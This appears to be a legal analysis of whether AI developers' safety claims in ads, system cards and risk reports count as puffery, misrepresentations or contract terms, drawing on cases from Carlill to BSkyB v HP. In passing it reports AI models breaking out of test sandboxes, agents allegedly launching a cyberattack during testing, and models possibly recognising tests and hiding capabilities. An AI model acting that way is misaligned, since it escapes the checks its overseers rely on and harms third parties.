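# Developers' published safety claims about AI models: puffery, representations or contractual terms, and who is liable for each

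## What developers publish about safety, and the three legal categories

Companies that train and release AI models, called developers in this report, usually publish statements about how safe their models are. Some appear in advertisements, others in technical reports, and a few in the contract that a customer accepts before using the product. If a customer loses money because one of these statements is false, whether the developer has to pay depends first on what kind of statement it was.

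English courts sort what a seller says before a sale into three categories. A puff is sales praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to rely on. A representation is a statement of fact that helps persuade the buyer to enter the contract, but that the seller does not guarantee. A term is a promise by the seller that something is true or will be done. Lawyers in the United States make similar distinctions. They call a puff "puffery", and their closest equivalent to a term is an "express warranty", a seller's factual statement or promise that became part of the bargain.

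The legal category of a safety claim depends on its wording and also on which document it appears in, who wrote it and who was likely to read it. "Safe for general use" could be puffery on a billboard and a contractual term in a signed purchase agreement. Statements a chatbot makes to users raise a different question from statements its maker makes about it.

### The documents and their readers

Advertising reaches the most people and contains the least detail. Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, in June 2026 under a state law against misleading trade practices, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains a good sample of the company's advertising. The sample includes LinkedIn posts for parents, a campaign in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm, another about a family tamale business, and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that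 likened GPT-5 to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes or invent information.

Launch announcements are part advertisement and part technical document. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) opens with the slogan that Fable 5 is a model "we've made safe for general use". A few lines later, Anthropic makes the much more specific claim that its safeguards pass queries on some topics to a less capable model and trigger on average in less than 5% of sessions, and then it gives the price. A business customer who reads only one document before buying probably reads this one, and a court would have to classify its mix of statements one by one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of a later version, is a similar mix, with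 a section on safety and alignment as well as a price per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill).

The fullest account of a model's safety that developers publish is the system card, which some call a model card. The developer's own staff write it, and it is published with the model to report its capabilities, tests, limits and safeguards. Specialists read it most closely. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a centre for AI security at the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre wanted to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, and did not test the models themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards as they come out, goes through the most recent one section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). His review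 covers dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards, the model's behaviour when it acts as an agent, and alignment, which is whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended.

Most customers will never read that far and are more likely to get the claims from a journalist. Pogorelec (2026), for example, reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 had blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. A buyer who acts on such an article has relied on the developer's claim at second hand.

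Unlike most advertisements, system cards change after publication, which makes it harder to base a legal claim on one. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it had added a changelog to their *System Card* (2026). Most of the corrections were small: a wrong model name on some figures, a wrong setting for one benchmark, American spelling. But according to the changelog, an earlier version had also described an initial form of certain safeguards, so a customer who bought on the first day had a slightly different text from one who bought on the third.

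One card can also cover two products. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for the 5.1 versions describes Fable as available for general use, with additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is available to approved organisations with some of those safeguards lifted. A sentence about "the model" may therefore be false of the product a particular customer bought, even if it is true of the other.

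Risk reports are rarer than system cards, which mostly record test results. A risk report uses such results to argue for a conclusion about danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) in eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic then lists reasons why it might be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests as tests more often than it believes. The natural audience for such an argument is regulators, outside evaluators and other safety researchers, and a procurement officer might read only the executive summary.

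A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. The central part of a framework is its thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the developer is supposed to act. Mowshowitz criticizes how Anthropic applies its thresholds, writing that marginal assessments are "a function of vibes", though he says most of the resulting decisions are good. If he is right about the method, an outsider would struggle to prove that Anthropic had broken its own policy.

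The last of these documents is the terms of service. The developer's lawyers write them, and almost every user accepts them, though few read them. Customers agree to these terms but not to the documents described above, so a safety claim in one of those documents needs some further legal route before it can bind the developer as a promise.

Which company publishes a document can matter too. OpenAI is a group of companies, and Florida sued five of them. According to the Florida Attorney General, the nonprofit parent sets the group's safety mission and publishes the specifications for how its models should behave, while a subsidiary manages the ChatGPT subscriptions. If that is correct, the company that makes some of the safety statements is not the company that sells the service. Under the rule of privity, generally only the parties to a contract can sue or be sued on it, so a subscriber would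 face a real obstacle in suing the parent for breach of contract over those statements.

### What each category costs the speaker

A puff gives the buyer no claim in contract or for misrepresentation. The court applies an objective test, asking how a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have understood the statement. If no reasonable person would have relied on it, the statement is a puff, even if this particular buyer believed it.

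A false representation is a misrepresentation if the buyer relied on it, meaning that it was at least one influence on the decision to contract. The basic remedy is rescission, in which the court unwinds the contract, the buyer returns what it received and the seller returns the price. A buyer can easily lose the right to rescind. In *Leaf v International Galleries*, the gallery had told a buyer that his painting was by Constable. He learned five years later that it was not, and the Court of Appeal held that he had waited too long. A buyer also loses the right by carrying on with the contract after learning the truth, or when the parties can no longer return what they received. That last limit seems to be a problem for AI services, since a customer cannot return the answers it has already received.

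Whether the buyer also gets damages depends on how blameworthy the false statement was. English law recognises three grades:

- Fraudulent misrepresentation. The speaker knew that the statement was false, did not believe it, or was reckless about whether it was true. The buyer can rescind and recover all the loss that flows directly from the fraud.
- Negligent misrepresentation. This is the default under the Misrepresentation Act 1967. Once the buyer has proved that the statement was false and induced the contract, the seller has to show that it had reasonable grounds to believe it, and did believe it, up to the time of the contract. If it cannot, it pays damages.
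- Innocent misrepresentation. The seller did have reasonable grounds. The buyer can rescind but has no right to damages, although the court may award them in place of rescission.

The burden of proof in the default case matters for AI developers because a customer can seldom find out what a developer's testers knew. Under the 1967 Act the customer does not have to, because the developer must produce the grounds for its belief, which in practice probably means its test records.

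If a statement is a term of the contract and proves untrue, the seller is in breach even if it took every care and had excellent reasons to believe the statement. The buyer recovers damages, and can also end the contract if the term was a "condition", meaning a term essential to the contract, or if the breach was serious enough. English lawyers call a less important term a "warranty", which is narrower than the American "express warranty".

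Misrepresentation and breach of contract also lead to different damages. Suppose a firm pays £100,000 for an AI system after the seller makes a claim about its safety. The system would be worth £120,000 if the claim were true, but the claim is false and the system is worth £40,000.

If the claim was a puff, the firm recovers nothing and bears the loss itself.

If the statement was a misrepresentation that carries damages, the court tries to put the firm in the position it would have been in if nobody had made the false statement. The court usually assumes that the firm would not have bought the system and would still have its £100,000. The firm instead has a system worth £40,000, so its damages are £100,000 − £40,000 = £60,000.

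If the claim was a term, the court tries to put the firm where it would have been if the promise had been kept. The firm would then own a system worth £120,000, so its damages are £120,000 − £40,000 = £80,000.

The extra £20,000 is the profit on a good bargain, and the buyer is entitled to it only if the claim was a promise. The contract measure can also be the smaller one. If the firm had overpaid, and the system would have been worth only £90,000 even if the claim were true, the contract measure would fall to £50,000 while the misrepresentation measure stayed at £60,000. A buyer who has made a bad bargain may prefer to sue for misrepresentation, or to rescind and ask for the whole £100,000 back.

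These figures compare only price and value. A system that leaks customer records or damages a client's network can cause losses many times its price, and disputes over safety claims will often be mainly about those further losses. A buyer who proves fraud recovers all losses directly caused by the false statement, while a buyer who proves breach of contract recovers only the kinds of loss that the parties could have had in mind when they made the contract.

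### Six claims

Six claims, lettered A to F, cover most of what developers publish about safety. They range from a statement of values to a statement about a particular group of users. The evidence for their wording is better for some claims than for others.

Claim A is OpenAI's statement, on a page of its website about safety and alignment, that safety is "core to our mission". The Florida Attorney General quotes it to argue that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as trustworthy. On the same page, OpenAI defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". The claim does not specify a product, test or level of risk.

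Claim B is a measured result that, in tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 does less than earlier models to break out of its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Pogorelec's headline describes this as "less sandbox-breaking behavior", and the system card has a section on sandbox escapes. Anyone with the test logs could check the result. But a customer who took it as a measure of how the model behaves in ordinary use would be reading too much into a test result.

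Claim C, that the risk from misaligned models is low, is a judgement. Anthropic's August risk report breaks it into narrower claims, one of which is "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". No instrument measures expected harm. Anthropic's staff judged it to be low by weighing many pieces of evidence, and another expert could weigh them differently without either making a factual error. Mowshowitz, writing about the 5.2 models, agrees that the risk remains low, but only "tentatively".

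Claim D is that OpenAI tests its experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. The wording comes from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in a suit over a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents allegedly launched during testing in July 2026. California's lawyers are summarising what they say OpenAI assured the public. An opponent's summary tends to be firmer than the original, so a court would want the sentences that OpenAI actually published. As summarised, the claim is about OpenAI's conduct, and records of how it ran its tests could show the claim to be true or false.

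Claim E is a promise about the future: "We will pause development unless adequate safeguards are in place." The wording is generic and not quoted from any particular company. A promise like this belongs in a safety framework, which developers revise. Anthropic's August risk report lists the changes made to its framework since the previous report, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of biological and chemical weapons. So even a reader who takes claim E at face value has to ask which version of the framework applies and who decides whether safeguards are "adequate".

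Claim F is that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The sources word it in three ways. The broadest wording comes from the Florida Attorney General, who alleges that OpenAI assured parents that the platform "is safe for teenage use". The LinkedIn post that Florida cites for this has a web address containing the words "chatgpt helps keep teens safe by default", which is a weaker claim because a product can help keep teenagers safe without being safe for them. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives the text of the advertisement as "always-on teen safety protections and additional parental controls are built into ChatGPT". Read literally, this describes features and could be true of a product that still harmed teenagers. A parent who sued on it would have to persuade the court that an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean more.

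## When a safety claim is too vague to sue on

Courts seldom have evidence of whether reasonable people would rely on a particular statement, so they judge a seller's claim that it was only puffery mostly from the wording. A statement is more likely to be puffery if nobody could test whether it is true, if it is plain exaggeration, or if it is the kind of praise that every seller gives its own goods. These are only signs, and a court may still enforce a statement that is both exaggerated and vague in places.

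### The smoke ball and the golf trainer

The best-known English example is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, which the Court of Appeal decided in December 1892 (reported in 1893). The company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball three times a day for two weeks. Mrs Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza and claimed the money. Among other defences, the company argued that the advertisement was a "mere puff". Lord Justice Lindley rejected this because the advertisement also said that the company had deposited £1,000 with the Alliance Bank, "shewing our sincerity in the matter". He could see no reason for including that statement except to tell readers that the offer was serious.

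The company also argued that the advertisement was too vague to bind it, since it put no time limit on the protection. Lindley agreed that the language was vague in some respects, but he found two or three reasonable meanings, and Carlill won under any of them. If a court needed to know how long the protection should last, he said, it could ask a chemist what was in the ball and a physician how long the effect would last. Lord Justice Bowen said that a person who makes extravagant promises probably does so because it pays, and that the extravagance is "no reason in law why he should not be bound by them".

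*Carlill* was about a promise to pay money, and developers do not usually promise to pay people whom their models harm. But Lindley used one sentence of the advertisement to judge how seriously to take another, and safety claims can be read the same way. A test method and a figure printed next to a safety claim would probably show that the developer meant the claim seriously, as the bank deposit did for the promise in *Carlill*. Expert witnesses could also give a meaning to a loose word such as "robust", as the chemist and the physician could have done for the smoke ball advertisement.

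American courts have ruled more often on the word "safe" itself. *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), decided by the Supreme Court of California, concerned the Golfing Gizmo, a golf ball on a cord for practising at home. The carton said "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player". A thirteen-year-old boy who had followed the instructions caught the cord with his club, and the ball hit him on the head and caused brain damage. The court held that the words on the carton were a statement of fact and not mere "puffing", because they described "an important characteristic of the product". It rejected the sellers' defence that they had meant only that the Gizmo was safe for a player who hit the ball squarely. They had designed it for beginners, who rarely hit the ball squarely, and in any case the court's test was what the consumer reasonably believed, not what the sellers had intended.

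The court listed earlier decisions that had also treated sellers' descriptions as factual: a vaporizer called "safe" and "practically foolproof", a cosmetic called "safe", and tyres called "safe" within stated limits. Anthropic's slogan that it has made Fable 5 "safe for general use" looks close to these. But a vaporizer has one use and a few ways of hurting somebody, so the buyer knows roughly what "safe" rules out, whereas a general-purpose model has far more uses and far more ways of causing harm. The California court also said that courts read unqualified safety statements generously in favour of injured consumers. A parent suing over claim F, that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, could use that principle, but a company that had lost money through a faulty model probably could not.

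### Uber and the "safest ride on the road"

Forty years after *Hauter*, taxi and car-service companies sued Uber in several federal courts over much the same advertising, and the courts disagreed. *L.A. Taxi Cooperative, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2015), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most useful ruling because the judge examined individual phrases. Nineteen taxi companies sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets a business sue a competitor for false advertising, and under California's own advertising laws. The judge applied the test that federal courts use in the western states, under which a statement is puffery if it is "extremely unlikely to induce consumer reliance". Specific claims induce reliance more than general ones do.

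In a false-advertising case against Uber, the judge treated the phrases "going the distance to put people first" and "background checks you can trust" as puffery because they couldn't be measured. But Uber had also claimed to set the "strictest safety standards possible", described its safety as "best in class", and compared its driver checks with those for taxi drivers. The judge thought these claims could be tested, and that a consumer who read them together could conclude that an Uber ride was "objectively and measurably safer" than a taxi ride, so he let most of the case continue.

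Uber also argued that phrases such as "we are committed to" make a sentence merely aspirational, but the judge did not accept this as a general rule. One of Uber's sentences said that it was committed to improving "the already best in class safety" of its platform. Nobody can measure the commitment, but the sentence also makes a claim about how safe the platform already is. A developer that wrote "we are committed to strengthening our industry-leading safeguards" would likewise be making a claim about its current safeguards.

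Uber's representatives had also made remarks to journalists, which appeared in independent and largely critical news articles about whether Uber was safe. The judge held that these remarks were not commercial speech, so the taxi companies could not sue over them under the Lanham Act. For the same reason, a competitor might be unable to bring such a claim over an AI executive's answer to a reporter.

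A federal judge in New York took the opposite view of very similar wording. He called the advertising "boastful and self-congratulatory", according to Tushnet (2016) in *XYZ Two Way Radio Service v. Uber Technologies, Inc., No. 15-cv-3015*. He also reasoned that if Uber had set the strictest standards possible at the outset, it could not "improve them every day". A Texas court had already held that "safest ride on the road" was puffery. Uber had promised this "wherever you are around the world", and the court thought a claim of that scope was clearly unverifiable, according to Tushnet (2016) in *Greater Houston Transportation Company v. Uber Technologies*.

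The New York plaintiffs then asked their judge to reconsider, arguing that safety claims are an exception to the puffery rule. The judge replied in his order in *XYZ Two Way Radio Service, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Eastern District of New York) that no such exception exists, and that a safety claim, like any other, has to be specific and verifiable to fall outside the rule. Courthouse News reported that a San Diego court relied heavily on *L.A. Taxi*, and that the parties to *L.A. Taxi* had dropped their case.

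Both the California and the New York rulings came on motions to dismiss, before any evidence, so the stage of the case does not explain the difference. The New York judge gave weight to the overall tone, while the California judge looked for measurable claims within the promotional language. The California approach seems better suited to launch announcements, which mix slogans with test results, because otherwise a developer could avoid liability for a false figure by surrounding it with enough praise. But the case law does not settle which approach is right, and a claimant with a choice of court would have good reason to prefer California.

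### Rulings on AI and automation

Most of the rulings on AI come from securities cases, in which shareholders claim that false statements inflated the share price. *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025), also known as *Shamoon v. GM*, was about robotaxis made by GM's subsidiary Cruise. Shareholders sued after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The judge gave different answers on four descriptions of the technology:

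- "Fully driverless". The shareholders said this meant that the cars drove without human input, and they alleged that remote workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The judge dismissed the claim. GM and Cruise had explained many times that the phrase meant no safety driver in the car, and in that sense it was true.
- "The human out of the loop". The judge held that investors could take this to mean no human input at all, so it could be false.
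- "Level 4". This is a grade in a published engineering standard. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions and brings the car to a safe stop if something fails. The shareholders alleged that remote operators took over some of the driving 2–4% of the time and that cars stalled in traffic. If so, the cars did not meet the standard, and the judge accepted that the statement could be false.
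- "Safer than a human driver". This claim failed because the shareholders gave no figures for how human drivers perform.

The judge did not call any of these statements puffery. "Fully driverless" could not support the suit because it had a settled meaning and was true in that sense. "Level 4" survived because the court could compare the cars with its definition. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Cooley, suggests instead that technical claims survive when a court lacks the expertise to evaluate them. That does not fit the opinion very well, since the judge worked through the standard's definitions and applied them to the allegations.

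The "Level 4" claims went ahead against Cruise and two of its executives, but not against GM, because the shareholders had not shown that anyone at GM knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. By June 2026 the shareholders were asking the court to let them sue as a class, according to Law360's case page *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*.

An Ohio judge drew the line more conventionally in a case against Upstart, which uses AI to decide who should get a loan. Bloomberg Law's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) reports that the judge treated calling the AI model a "fairly magical thing" as puffery, but found the claim that it had a "significant advantage" over models based on FICO scores, the standard American credit scores, specific enough to sue on. As Mealey's *Judge* (2023) summarised the ruling, shareholders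 could verify whether the model approved more loans at lower rates than traditional systems. Although "significant" is vague, the claim compared the model with a named alternative on a specific result. The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) reported a new shareholder suit against Upstart in April 2026.

In August 2025 a California federal court dismissed a shareholder suit over AI claims by GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, partly because its executives had said "we believe", "we think" and "we feel". Pao and colleagues call such qualifiers "an effective defensive tool". That may be too strong, because an opinion can still imply untrue facts and the court had other reasons for dismissing the suit. National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025) quotes one of the statements as "we already have 14 AI features available to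 our customers", which anyone could check by counting the features. The shareholders lost on the statements about AI capabilities because they did not identify any feature that fell short.

*SEC v. SolarWinds* may be the closest case to a dispute over a system card. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, sued the software company SolarWinds over its statements about cybersecurity. The company had posted a "Security Statement" on its website, mainly for customers, that described its password rules and controls on access to its systems. It had also praised its security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts. In July 2024 a New York federal judge dismissed the claims about this publicity as puffery but let the fraud claim about the Security Statement go forward, since investors could read the website too. The SEC dropped the case in November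 2025, so no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent.

In April 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, found two founders liable for fraud without a trial in *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak ("Itzik") On, et al*. The founders, a brother and sister, had persuaded Kevin Kulak to lend their start-up $250,000. Their slides said that its app "provides fully autonomous exercise coach" and analysed users' movements in real time. One of the founders later admitted that there had been no working product, only a "vision". The founders argued that the slides were forward-looking, but the court answered that they were written in the present tense and never described the technology as unfinished.

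Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) treats the decision as a signal that Delaware courts will not always excuse exaggerated AI claims as puffery. But the opinion does not discuss puffery, and the case was easy because the product did not exist. A Delaware ruling from the previous month is better evidence of which statements count as puffery, although it does not involve AI. *Chancery Holds Specific Oral Statements About Post-Closing Plans May Exceed Mere Puffery* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues) reports that a magistrate refused to dismiss fraud claims based on oral statements made during the sale of a business.

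### What changes when the reader is an investor

In the securities cases, the court asks how a reasonable investor would have understood the statement, and it assumes this investor is well informed. The judge in the GM case counted earnings calls, a company safety report and press coverage of remote operators against the shareholders. A passenger who had seen only the words "fully driverless" in an advertisement would have a better argument than an investor that the words meant no human help. A parent who had seen an advertisement for ChatGPT but never opened a system card would also have a better argument for taking the advertisement at its word.

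Shareholders must also give particular facts that strongly suggest the speaker lied or was reckless, before they can see the company's internal documents. A customer who sues for breach of contract or under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 does not carry that burden, so a customer might still win on the same words after a court dismisses a shareholder suit over an AI claim. Customers can use the securities rulings to see which phrases a court considers specific enough to test. Kulak's case is closer to a customer's, because he dealt with the founders directly and sued them for ordinary fraud.

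### "Core to our mission" and "our safest model yet"

On its own, claim A, OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", is almost certainly puffery. The closest phrase in the cases is "going the distance to put people first", and the *L.A. Taxi* judge accepted that statements about the "high priority" a company gives to something may be puffery. Budgets and staffing records might show that OpenAI had neglected safety, but no particular level of spending makes safety "core".

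A claimant would do better to sue on the whole campaign. The *L.A. Taxi* judge cited an earlier ruling about Toyota, which had advertised itself as prioritising and even "obsessing over" safety. The court in that case considered the campaign as a whole and found more than puffery. Florida quotes claim A together with OpenAI's statements about protections for teenagers. The puffery defence may also be weaker against Florida because it is a public authority suing under a statute.

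"Our safest model yet" is harder to classify. Suppose a developer prints it above a chart showing that the new model complied with 2% of harmful requests in a test, compared with 5% for the previous model. Even without the chart, the slogan is narrower than "safest ride on the road", because it compares the model only with the developer's own earlier ones. Some American courts have treated "safer" and "safest" as factual for physical products. The *L.A. Taxi* judge cited such decisions, including one in which the court reasoned that buyers might assume the seller had done some testing. But "safest" does not specify a danger, and a model can be better than its predecessor at refusing to help with weapons but worse at responding to a user in distress.

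The chart gives the slogan a meaning, much as GM's explanations did for "fully driverless", and this can help either side. If the true figure for the new model was 6%, both the slogan and the chart are false, and the developer could hardly call the slogan puffery. If the figures are right but the new model is worse with distressed users, the developer will say that it claimed an improvement only on the test in the chart. A consumer might answer that "safest" in large type means more than a test result, and a court could well agree if it reads the announcement as an ordinary person would.

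A claimant would still need evidence about the comparison, which the GM shareholders lacked when they challenged "safer than a human driver". Results for earlier models are easier to find than data on human drivers, because developers often publish them. The exact comparison also matters. According to Pao and colleagues, a federal appeals court ruled for Tesla in December 2025 partly because Elon Musk had said that humans drove more safely with the help of its driving technology, not that the technology was safer than a human driver. Similarly, a developer that calls a model "our safest model yet" does not promise that it is safe, because the model could be less dangerous than earlier ones and still be dangerous.

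### Does the rule reward vagueness?

A developer that publishes detailed test results gives a claimant far more statements to check than one that publishes only slogans. If the law of puffery makes it legally safer to say little than to publish details, system cards will get shorter and less useful. Some lawyers already advise companies to be less technical. In their January article *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) write that "plain, nontechnical language" is safer in public statements, because courts measure technical terms against their definitions. They also predict that companies may turn to less precise descriptions, a trend they call "unfortunate but foreseeable".

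The cases support this advice less than they might seem to. "Completely safe" is plain language, and the makers of the Golfing Gizmo lost their case over it. "The human out of the loop" is hardly technical either. In the GM case, detailed disclosure protected the company, because GM and Cruise had explained what "fully driverless" meant and had told the public about their remote operators. Disclosure also helped Uber in New York, where the judge found that its claims about background checks were not false, partly because its website explained how the checks varied from place to place. A developer is therefore in a better position if it publishes a test's limits along with the result.

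Vagueness can also put off lenders and customers. Kulak relied on slides about a working app when he lent his money, and he might well have refused if the founders had shown him a "vision". Business customers who have to justify a purchase will want figures. This reply is weaker for consumers. Companies presumably pay for slogans because slogans sell, which is hard to reconcile with the legal assumption that no reasonable buyer relies on them.

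Large developers are also losing the option of saying nothing about safety. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and, by the time each model is released, a transparency report, which can be a system card. Pao, Brien and Quinn point out that every such document gives courts more evidence for testing a company's broader statements, so a vague slogan may become legally riskier once the details are public.

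The objection still has some force for information that no law requires developers to publish. A developer that voluntarily publishes the results of an extra test takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by not publishing. Under English law, a false statement can let a customer rescind the contract even if the developer made it honestly and carefully.

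## When a safety claim is a statement of fact that can be false

A developer may not be liable for a safety claim even if it is too specific to be puffery, because the claim may be true or the customer may not have relied on it. A customer who sues for misrepresentation in England must prove that the developer stated an existing fact, that the statement was false, and that it helped persuade the customer to sign. To get damages, the customer must also prove a loss. With published safety claims, the hardest points to prove are usually that the developer stated a fact and that it was false. Developers tend to report tests, give opinions and describe plans, and any of these can mislead a reader without containing a plainly untrue sentence.

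### From the statement to the loss

To be a statement of fact, a safety claim must describe the past or the present, as "The model refused 98% of the harmful requests in our test" does. "The model will be safe" is a prediction and "we think the model is safe" is an opinion, although courts sometimes find that predictions and opinions imply a statement of fact.

The court then asks whether the statement was false as a reasonable reader would have understood it. Trivial errors do not count. If the true refusal rate was 97.9%, only slightly different from the published rate, no customer would have decided differently. A statement can also be true when published but false by the time the customer signs.

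A customer can have a claim even if the false statement was only one of the reasons for signing. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a man lent money to a company partly because of a false statement in its prospectus and partly because of his own mistake about the security he would get, and he won. The customer also does not have to check whether the statement is true. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor told the buyer of a share in his practice that it earned £300 a year. The buyer did not inspect the accounts, which would have shown £200, but the Court of Appeal still let him out of the contract. In *Attwood v Small* (1838), by contrast, the buyer sent his own agents to verify the seller's claims about some mines and steelworks, relied on their mistaken report, and lost.

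These old cases do not fit well with how businesses buy AI. A bank that buys a model because its own trial went well resembles the buyer in *Attwood*, and may have a weaker claim than a bank that tests nothing and trusts the system card, which resembles the buyer in *Redgrave*. But even a bank that runs a careful trial probably relies on the developer for risks it cannot test itself, such as whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

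The customer need not have read the system card. A safety claim that reached the customer through a journalist can count as a representation to them if the developer meant buyers to learn of it that way. That intention is easier to infer for a launch announcement than for a risk report written for regulators.

### What the developer knew

Fraud requires dishonesty or recklessness. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power. They assumed that official consent was a formality, but the authorities refused it. The House of Lords held that a false statement is not fraud if the speaker honestly believes it, however carelessly. A developer whose staff sincerely believed a faulty test result would have the same defence.

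That defence is not enough under section 2(1) of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*, because the developer must also prove that it had reasonable grounds for the belief. It must have had those grounds when each customer signed, not only when it published the card. If it discovered in October that a September test was faulty, it could not rely on that test against a customer who signed in November. The section applies only between the parties to a contract, so a claimant who has no contract with the developer needs another legal basis for the claim.

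Section 2(1) can also be expensive, because it makes a careless speaker liable as if he had been fraudulent. The courts have taken those words literally and award damages on the same wide basis as for fraud. A revision guide from Oxford University Press calls this interpretation controversial.

If the developer proves reasonable grounds, the customer can hope only for damages in place of rescission, under section 2(2). Estates Gazette's *Damages in lieu of rescission* explains that the court's power to award them seems to disappear if the customer has already lost the right to rescind. Since customers of AI services may be unable to rescind at all, an innocent misrepresentation could leave them without a remedy.

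American law puts more of the burden on the customer. To prove fraud, the customer generally has to show that the speaker made a false statement of material fact, knew it was false or was reckless about it, and intended the customer to rely on it. The customer must also have justifiably relied on it and lost money as a result. For negligent misrepresentation, the customer has to prove a lack of reasonable care instead of dishonesty, and some states, including New York, also require a special relationship between the two sides. A material misstatement can let the customer undo the contract even if the speaker made it innocently.

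Suppose a published safety score is wrong because an engineer mislabelled a column of results. In England, the developer would have to show that it had checked the figures properly. In New York, the customer would first have to persuade the court that a software subscription created a special relationship, and then show that the developer had not checked the figures properly.

### BSkyB v HP

The degree of fault made a difference of hundreds of millions of pounds in *BSkyB v HP* (2010), an English case about what a technology supplier said to win a contract. In 2000 the broadcaster Sky invited bids for a new customer management system and chose EDS, which Hewlett-Packard later bought. The contract set a go-live date of 31 July 2001 and a baseline budget of £47.6 million. Sky contended that the system was not complete until March 2006 and cost about £265 million, according to SCL's *BSkyB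 v EDS* (2010), an account of the judgment by two barristers.

Sky alleged that EDS had misrepresented its resources, the time and cost of the project, its technology and its methods. The judge, Mr Justice Ramsey, rejected all but the allegation about time. He read EDS's statement that it "had the resources" in context to mean that the group could find suitable staff as the project needed them, which EDS had reasonable grounds to believe. On cost, he found that EDS had made a proper estimate.

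The false statement about time, quoted in The In-House Lawyer, was that EDS had carried out "a proper analysis of the amount of elapsed time needed" to go live. Nobody at EDS had worked out what the work was, in what order to do it or how many people it would take. Joe Galloway, who managed the bid, had instead offered a date that Sky wanted to hear. EDS was liable for misrepresentation because it claimed to have done an analysis that it had not done. Missing the date would not have been enough by itself, since large IT projects often run late. A developer that writes "we tested this model extensively before release" is making the same type of statement as EDS did, and its own records could prove it false.

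The contract limited EDS's liability to £30 million, but the limit did not apply to fraud, and Ramsey found that Galloway had been fraudulent. In a second judgment about costs, *BSkyB Limited v HP Enterprise Services UK Limited*, Ramsey (2010) recorded that EDS had accepted that the damages came to at least £270 million. He also found there that only Galloway had been dishonest, so one manager's lie was enough to remove the limit for the whole company.

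Sky had unusually good evidence. Galloway's colleagues had objected to his dates at the time, and he then lied to the court about having an MBA. Sky's barrister discredited the degree by obtaining one from the same website for his dog, with better marks. Few customers of an AI developer will have evidence this strong, but internal messages in which testers object to a published result could serve much the same purpose.

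### When a true score misleads

English law does not generally require a seller to volunteer bad news, but a seller who does speak must not leave out facts that change the meaning of what he says. Lawyers call a statement that leaves out such facts a half-truth. In *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), the seller of an estate correctly described its farms as let to tenants but did not add that the tenants had given notice to leave. The court treated the description as a misrepresentation.

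Claim B, the measured result that Claude Mythos 5.2 does less than earlier models to break out of its sandbox, is literally true if Anthropic's logs match the published figures. It could still be a half-truth, but a customer would have to show that the result implied something more and that this implication was false.

A published test result may imply that the model behaves as well in ordinary use as it did in the test. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes two older products for which this inference failed. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese into English as accurately as humans do. Outside researchers found it less accurate than humans when they judged whole documents or compared it with expert translators. In the same year, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California tested Amazon's face-recognition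 service, Rekognition, on members of Congress at its default setting, and it wrongly matched 28 of them with mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, but it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise them was in manuals that users did not read.

An accuracy figure for Rekognition measured at a 99% confidence threshold would have been true but still misleading to a police force that used the software at 80%. Similarly, a sandbox result may depend on monitoring software or instructions that a customer's system lacks. Anthropic has some protection because it warned in its August risk report that its models may recognise when they are being tested. A customer who read that warning could hardly say that the sandbox result implied identical behaviour everywhere. But the warning would protect Anthropic less against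 a customer who saw only the result in a sales presentation.

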